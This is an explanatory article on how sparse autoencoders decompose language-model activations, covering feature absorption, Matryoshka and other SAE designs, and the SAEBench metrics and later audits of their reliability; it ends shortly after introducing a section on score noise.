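# Evaluating sparse autoencoders: feature absorption, SAEBench and Matryoshka SAEs

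## How sparse autoencoders work and why they are hard to check

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), by a group mostly at the AI company Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) made SAEs popular for language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025) described SAEs and their close relatives as the field's most popular way of decomposing a network without labelled data.

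People can use an SAE to monitor a model for a particular concept, or to change the model's behaviour by turning one part up or down. This works if the parts are what they appear to be, but often they are not quite. Researchers have developed the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained differently to reduce one such fault, feature absorption, and have built a benchmark, SAEBench, for comparing SAEs.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

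A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, and most of what follows treats activations this way. In some parts of the model, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

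Interpreting language models one neuron at a time has worked poorly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

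*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives the best-known explanation for why a single neuron can respond to many concepts. On its hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Concepts represented this way are called features. Neurons are the coordinate axes of the space, so if the feature directions don't line up with the axes, each neuron responds partly to many features.

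*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which three colours are stored in only two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the reading for each colour is the dot product of the activation with that colour's arrow. When only red is present, red reads 1 while green and blue each read −½, so setting negative readings to zero gives the right answer. When red and green are present together, each reads ½, which is still recognisable. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every colour reads 0. The packing therefore works as long as few features are present at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same condition for the general case, where most possible collisions never happen if only a small subset of features is active on any input.

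All this assumes that features are directions. Sharkey and colleagues split that assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, into two claims: a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and it represents a concept's intensity by the vector's length. There is good evidence that many concepts behave this way, but in some models not all of them do.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, because mixing features in one neuron can lower a model's loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

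Since October 2026, several researchers have questioned whether neurons are really so mixed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread its classic examples. The figure is rough and depends on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable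 Basis*, agree that most neurons have one dominant role but find that some are polysemantic. The original motive for SAEs is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023, though their design is still based on the superposition hypothesis.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If features are overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. An SAE does it in two steps, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write as

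$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

Here *x* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers. The first line is the encoder, which multiplies *x* by a weight matrix $W_E$, adds a list of constants $b_E$ (the bias), and applies ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number with zero. The result *h* is a list of *m* numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. A latent fires when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Its matrix $W_D$ has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's column by that latent's number in *h*, then adds up the results and a second bias $b_D$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

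The SAE's width, *m*, is usually much larger than *d*. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and they studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the following loss as small as possible over a very large set of activations (8 billion in that study):

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h \rVert_1$$

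The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the *d* entries of *x* and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty. It multiplies the L1 norm $\lVert h \rVert_1$, the sum of the latents' strengths, by λ, a number the developer chooses to set the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, a wide SAE could reproduce activations from arbitrary mixtures of hundreds of latents, which nobody could interpret. Developers also hold the decoder's columns at a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent's strength and lengthening its column to match.

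What developers really want to keep low is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. A count moves in jumps, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the L1 sum stands in for it. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and relies on the L1 penalty to push weak latents down to zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the *K* strongest latents for each input and zeroes the rest.
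- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the *B* × *K* strongest values across a batch of *B* inputs, so that one input may use more latents than another while the average stays at *K*.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value that falls below it.

An SAE recovers thousands of numbers from a few hundred, which is impossible in general but possible when nearly all of the thousands are zero. Engineers have long used this fact in compressed sensing. Exact recovery is still computationally hard, and Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker method. A stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

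### Features, latents and the tools for comparing them

In the language of SAE research, a latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is something the language model itself uses. Early work such as *Towards Monosemanticity* used "feature" for both. Sharkey and colleagues note that many authors now say "latent" for the SAE's units because "feature" had come to cover several different ideas, and that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. The distinction matters because training rewards only sparse reconstruction, so whether a latent matches something the model uses has to be tested separately. Looking meaningful is not enough evidence of a match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among the methods that can yield plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

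Researchers use a handful of standard tools to test a latent against a concept.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept directly from activations. Given the activations for many words, each labelled by whether the word begins with S, the probe learns a direction that separates the two groups.

A **k-sparse probe** is a linear probe that can use only *k* latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". Their probe for "starts with L" improved sharply when it could use two latents instead of one.

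**Ablation** means setting a latent to zero and watching what changes downstream. When Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on Arabic script, their model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

**Precision** is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of that model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires, so the latent's precision is 81%. Precision rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active.

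**Recall** is the share of true cases on which the latent fires. The same Arabic latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic latent fired on each one.

The sparsity setting, L0, affects the tradeoff between precision and recall. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested on first letters, a low L0 tended to give latents with high precision and low recall, and a high L0 gave the reverse. Their F1 score combines the two measures. A developer who sets L0 is therefore also influencing, often without knowing it, whether the latents tend to miss the right tokens or fire on wrong ones.

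### No list of true features

Probes, precision and recall all require a concept that someone has thought of in advance and can label. First letters and alphabets are easy to label, but most of an SAE's thousands of latents have no such label, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the whole set against. The true features are known only in toy models, where researchers plant them.

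Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for whether an SAE was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the SAE and its data, did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead read latents by hand, counted how often latents fired, checked the reconstruction error and experimented on toy models.

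Researchers then mostly settled on what they could measure, reconstruction error at a given L0. A developer trains SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plots the error against L0, and a new design counts as better if its error is lower at the same L0. Some developers also put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions get. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. An SAE that drops so much of the activation cannot be a complete account of the model, so it is reasonable to require good reconstruction.

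An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with few active latents and still not be interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues show this with an extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width whose L0 is 1. It could be a TopK SAE with *K* = 1, no biases, and one latent for every activation the model could produce. Each latent's encoder and decoder weights point along its own activation, so every activation matches its own latent best. Only that latent fires, with a strength equal to the activation's length, and the decoder returns the activation exactly. The error is zero and the sparsity is the best possible, so no SAE could beat this one on the standard plot of error against sparsity. But it is a lookup table in which each latent means something like "this word, at this point in this text", and a person who read all of them would learn nothing about which concepts the model uses or how it combines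 them.

### Feature splitting and feature composition

The same pressure acts on real SAEs, which have limited width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its known effects.

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one general latent as the SAE gets wider. Suppose a model represents a comma as the sum of two vectors, one for "punctuation" and one for "comma in particular". An SAE with a latent for each vector would activate both at every comma. A single latent pointing along the sum would reconstruct the comma just as well, with only one latent active and a lower L1 penalty. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty drops from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. If the SAE does the same for periods and question marks, it ends up with a latent for each mark and none for punctuation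 in general.

Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a fault. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of latents for base64, a way of encoding data as text, went from one to three to many as they widened the SAE from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them at first, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text, so splitting revealed a distinction they had not expected the model to draw. Chanin and colleagues also regard the split between upper-case and lower-case L as harmless, since both latents are easy to find. Bussmann and colleagues are more worried, because the language model may well use the general concept of punctuation after the SAE has lost its single latent for it, and anyone studying that concept would first have to find every fragment.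 They cite work by Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the latents in an SAE of doubled width represented anything new, while the rest represented the smaller SAE's concepts more sparsely.

Feature composition is harder to defend. The SAE merges logically unrelated concepts that occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into one latent for "red triangle". Given ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE can describe every coloured shape with twenty latents, two of which fire each time. If it instead has a hundred latents, one for each combination, only one needs to fire. The wider SAE gets a better sparsity score but has no latent for red, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

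Extra width makes both effects worse, because it provides room for the additional latents that merging requires. Bussmann and colleagues point out that larger SAEs reach a lower training loss but often perform worse on practical tasks. This differs from most of deep learning, where a larger network with a lower training loss is better.

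## Feature absorption and the nested training meant to reduce it

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting or composition because the general latent still fires on most of the cases it should, and a researcher who reads its strongest examples will label it with confidence. But it fails to fire on particular cases because a more specific latent represents its direction instead. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found it in every SAE they tested.

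After ordinary feature splitting, the narrower latents together still cover the general latent's cases. With absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should, and these exceptions follow no rule a person would guess. Someone using such a latent to monitor a model for biased or deceptive behaviour would have no warning of which cases it misses.

### A latent that misses "short"

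The main example comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 language models. The SAE is on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B and has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although a linear probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

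The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues used ablation to check whether the model relies on that component. Their prompt listed some words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". They measured the model's score for S minus its average score for the other 25 letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent. They then removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, and ablating the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from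 the S direction inside latent 1085, not from other information about the word.

### Why training for sparsity produces absorption

Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy, in which a child feature appears only when its parent does. For example, a feature for the word "short" is a child of a feature for "starts with S", which also appears with other words.

Chanin and colleagues isolated this cause in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed one feature (the child) so that it fired only when another (the parent) also fired. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder column of the child's latent became the sum of both features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

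They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let *p* and *c* be the directions of the parent and child, perpendicular and of length 1, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The proof considers an SAE with these weights and no biases:

| | Encoder weights | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | *p* − δ*c* | *p* |
| Child latent | *c* | *c* + δ*p* |

If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires at strength 1, the child latent stays off, and the reconstruction is *p*. If both features are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, which gives

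$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ. Now suppose, as in the toy model, that the parent fires on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The parent then appears alone on 20% of inputs, and the average sum of latent strengths, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ, is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2-\delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

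Full absorption cuts this term from 0.30 to 0.25 without making reconstruction worse. The proof compares only weights of this form, so it does not guarantee that training will reach full absorption, although the toy SAE did reach it.

This calculation overstates the usual saving because the child latent's decoder column has length √2 at full absorption, whereas developers normally hold columns at a fixed length. With a column of length 1, the child latent has to fire at √2, and the term comes to 0.20 + 0.05√2, or about 0.271, which is still below 0.30. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this result and extend the argument to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. In a TopK SAE, full absorption frees one of the *K* places for another latent, which can then reduce the reconstruction error elsewhere.

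Absorption is partial because real features vary in strength. An absorbing latent represents parent and child in a fixed ratio, so when the parent is unusually strong, the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. In another run, the parent was absent for 5% of the child's firings, and the parent latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present.

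### Measuring absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on first letters, where the right answer is obvious. Their absorption rate takes five steps for each letter:

1. Train a linear probe to detect the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter with k-sparse probes, adding another latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This step keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
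3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on those words. A word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of such cases by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

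The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect a fairly wide range of values to work as well. For example, any cutoff between 0.5 and 3.0 would work for the ablation gap, because a typical absorbing latent has an effect above 6 while all the others stay well below 0.5.

The metric probably undercounts absorption because it excludes partial absorption, by requiring the main latents to be completely off, and cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changing the word's activation after that has little effect on the answer. SAEBench's revised metric uses the alignment between latents and the probe instead of the effect of changing activations.

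Within those limits, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets that the researchers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely by letter and showed no clear pattern by layer, but it rose with width and with sparsity. Making an SAE narrower or denser is a limited remedy, because a narrower SAE has room for fewer concepts and a denser one tends to have first-letter latents that fire on the wrong words. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the linear probe at identifying first letters.

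### Matryoshka SAEs

Since the loss itself favours absorption, Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, each time from a longer initial run of latents, or prefix. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

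where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes, and the auxiliary term, weighted by α, helps prevent latents from going permanently silent. The main experiments used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The early latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training pushes them towards general concepts. Later latents can specialise, but if one of them takes over part of an early latent's job, the shorter prefixes lose that part.

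In a nested version of the running example, the first prefix contains only the parent latent, with its decoder column fixed at *p*, and the second adds the child latent. Without absorption, the first prefix reconstructs *p* + *c* as *p*, a squared error of 1 on the 5% of inputs that contain the child. With full absorption, the parent latent is off on those inputs and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the first prefix's average error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.05λ, or by 0.10λ if the penalty applies to each prefix separately, as in Bussmann and colleagues' toy model. Since λ is usually far below 1 (it was 0.00003 in the toy model of the absorption study), full absorption now increases the total loss. A little absorption still lowers it, because the added error grows with δ² and the sparsity saving grows only with δ. If the penalty is counted once, the best δ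 is λ/2.

Bussmann and colleagues found a more natural example in a small language model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent SAE fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

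On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. Losing two points of it is a small drawback compared with a tenfold drop in absorption, and at higher L0 the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer with five prefixes. Using three prefixes gave better reconstruction but more absorption than five, while using ten lowered absorption slightly but made reconstruction and interpretability scores considerably worse.

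Matryoshka SAEs did not show this advantage when Bussmann and colleagues tested them on models trained only on board games, where researchers can list in advance the board features they expect to find. The Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features about as well as other designs at low L0, and slightly worse at high L0 on a chess model. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the drop may be partly because the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions. The strongest evidence for Matryoshka training comes from first-letter features, and it may not carry over to every kind of feature.

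### Feature hedging

Each short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, which makes it prone to feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has too few latents to give correlated features one each, it mixes them. Sparsity causes absorption, but hedging comes from the reconstruction error. This is because squared error is lower when one latent roughly reproduces two features than when it reproduces one exactly. Narrowing an SAE reduces absorption but makes hedging worse.

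In the example where the first prefix contains only the parent latent, training can also choose that latent's decoder column. If the latent fires at strength 1 whenever the parent is present, the best column is the average of the inputs on which it fires. A fifth of those inputs contain the child, so the average is *p* + 0.2*c*. The squared error is then 0.20 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.04, against 0.05 for the correct column, *p*. The latent then represents "starts with S" plus a little of "short", even when the word is "sand".

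Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on features with these same rates, and the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's. The ratio exceeds a fifth because the encoder also picks up some of the child direction, which makes the latent fire more strongly on inputs that contain the child. A heavier L1 penalty did not help, since mixing in the child, which never appears without the parent, does not make the latent fire more often.

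To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, their decoder columns should shift along the new latents' directions by more than chance. They did, and the shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present in those with 65,536. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such code.

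Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but introduces some hedging. The longer prefixes in the full loss limit this hedging, because on inputs with the parent alone the surplus 0.2*c* is an error, and the child latent is off and cannot correct it. If both prefixes in the running example have equal weight, the best share of *c* falls from 0.2 to about 0.11.

Chanin and colleagues propose multiplying each prefix's loss by a weight, β. Setting every β to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting every β to 0 except the one for the full set of latents gives an ordinary SAE. Hedging adds some of the child direction to the parent latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so an intermediate weight can make the two roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave an almost perfect SAE.

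They then trained these "balance" Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five prefixes, giving each prefix a fixed fraction of the weight of the next longer one. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on feature splitting, k-sparse probing and a test of how cleanly ablation removes one concept, and absorption stayed low. On a closely related test of removing misleading correlations, higher fractions worked better, and the researchers could not explain why the two tests gave different results.

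Bussmann and colleagues had tried and rejected a different reweighting, in proportion to the number of latents each prefix adds. It improved the language model's predictions from the reconstruction but worsened absorption. How far to reduce the inner weights depends on which fault matters more to the user, and no single weight suits every feature. When Chanin and colleagues gave the three children in their toy model different frequencies (2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings), the best weight still left the most common child slightly hedged and the rarest slightly absorbed.

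### Two alternatives from 2026

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, keeps a single reconstruction and penalizes pairs of latents with similar decoder columns. It pairs each latent with the one whose column is closest in direction. The penalty for each pair is the sum of the L2 norms of the two latents' activations across a batch, multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of their columns.

For 100 inputs from the running example, with columns of length 1, the two square roots add up to √25 + √5, or about 7.2, without absorption and √20 + √10, or about 7.6, with full absorption. This sum is lower without absorption, whereas the L1 penalty is lower with it. The cosine factor widens the gap between the two sums, since it is 0 for perpendicular columns and 0.5 after full absorption.

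On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 100 and averaged over five training runs, the absorption rate was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.066 for C²R and 0.036 for Matryoshka. Their reconstruction scores were 0.962, 0.963 and 0.960 respectively, where 1 means that the language model's output probabilities do not change. C²R therefore scored only 0.003 higher than Matryoshka on reconstruction, although Jin and colleagues present it as the better compromise because it does not sacrifice reconstruction. On layer 20, C²R and Matryoshka tied on reconstruction, and Matryoshka again had slightly less absorption. C²R has a clearer lead in keeping decoder columns distinct from one another, which its penalty directly encourages.

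*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. The method assigns latents to parents and lets a child latent fire only if its parent does, which rules out full absorption between a parent and its own children. It trains the levels together with a nested loss like the Matryoshka one. On GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their main drawback is that they have more dead latents, which never fire. A child assigned to an inactive parent cannot fire or improve, so the method periodically moves dead latents to parents that need more children.

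## SAEBench and whether its scores can be trusted

An SAE with little absorption can still be poor in other ways, so SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics. Karvonen and colleagues did not combine the metrics into one number because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. Later studies have tested the metrics and found some much more reliable than others.

### The eight metrics

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The evaluator replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and computes

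$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's usual loss when predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A mediocre one can come close, because zeroing the activation is so damaging. If the three losses were 2.5, 3 and 12, the score would be 0.95, although a rise from 2.5 to 3 is large for a language model.

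Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. GPT-4o mini writes the description from passages that activate the latent. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, then uses the description to pick out 4 activating passages from a set that also contains 10 random ones. The score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that answered "no" for every passage would be right about 10 times out of 14, so the useful range starts near 0.71.

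Sparse probing uses k-sparse probes, mainly with a single latent. That latent is the one whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept. The 35 yes-or-no tasks cover professions, product reviews, human and programming languages, and news topics.

The absorption metric still uses first letters, but it also counts partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. For words where the main latents contribute less along the probe's direction than the activation contains, it measures what share of the SAE's total along that direction comes from other latents. In the earlier parent-and-child example, the main latent contributes 1 − δ and the child latent δ, so the score is δ. Under the default settings, any other latent that points even slightly along the probe's direction counts, so part of the score may come from small overlaps unrelated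 to absorption.

The other four metrics test whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents. RAVEL does this by trying to change one fact without changing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The evaluator encodes the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE. A mask, trained on thousands of examples, selects the latents that carry a city's country. The evaluator copies those latents' values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result, puts it back into the model and has the model complete sentences about Paris. The cause score is how often the country changes as intended, the isolation score is how often other facts stay the same, and RAVEL averages the two. Copying no latents would leave both country and language unchanged, and copying all of them would tend to change both, so either would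 score about 0.5.

Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents can remove a model's dangerous biology knowledge. The evaluator picks latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia text, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, the model's accuracy falls on biology questions but stays above 99% on unrelated subjects such as history and geography.

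Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. If every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluator ablates the latents most closely tied to gender and retests the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90%, the SCR score is 0.5, the share of the gap that the ablation closed.

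Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and attorney, and ablates the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the others' by 2, the score is 0.10.

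### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and P-anneal. They had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to about 1,000, and all were trained on the same data in the same order.

Reconstruction was a poor guide to the other scores. For the widest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka, though fifth in reconstruction, did best on five of the eight metrics at L0 values of 40 to 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Its lead was clearest on absorption and SCR, at 30–40%. On sparse probing, all the designs scored within a narrow range.

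Widening the SAEs generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But absorption worsened for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs got worse at SCR. The researchers suspect that feature splitting or absorption caused the decline in SCR. SCR ablates a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but the decline persisted when they varied that number. They describe Matryoshka as the only design that gets better at separating concepts as it widens. However, their results also show ReLU SAEs improving on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though these started with the lowest scores of any design.

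Matryoshka's lead has two limits. At an L0 above 200, it was often no better than the alternatives, and the widest ReLU SAEs did best on single-latent probing. On Pythia-160M, its SCR advantage disappeared, which leaves the main ranking dependent on one layer of one model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the advantage disappeared because the smaller model handles concepts such as professions less well, which is plausible but untested.

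### SAEs with random parts

If a benchmark measures what an SAE has learned, SAEs that could learn very little should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder columns keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
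- With a frozen encoder, the encoder directions stay random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each column can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160 and averaged over three runs:

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
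|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline matched trained SAEs on both tasks. Across three layers in the two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

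The experiment shows that a good score on these metrics is weak evidence that an SAE's decoder directions match the model's own features. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, and the soft limit lets the decoder change substantially. A column of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. But this explains only part of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

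They did not compare absorption, unlearning, SCR or TPP, and they did not freeze any Matryoshka SAEs. Their results therefore do not show whether Matryoshka training reduces absorption, the main benefit claimed for it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps explain why a random decoder lowers probing scores so little. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, shuffled the decoder columns of a trained SAE so that each latent was paired with the wrong direction. Probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.69 on automated interpretability, roughly what a judge would get by always answering "no".

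### Noise and the power to tell SAEs apart

The rest of Chanin's audit examined how much each score changes when the same SAE is scored again, how well it separates different SAEs, and whether it matches the ground truth where that is known.

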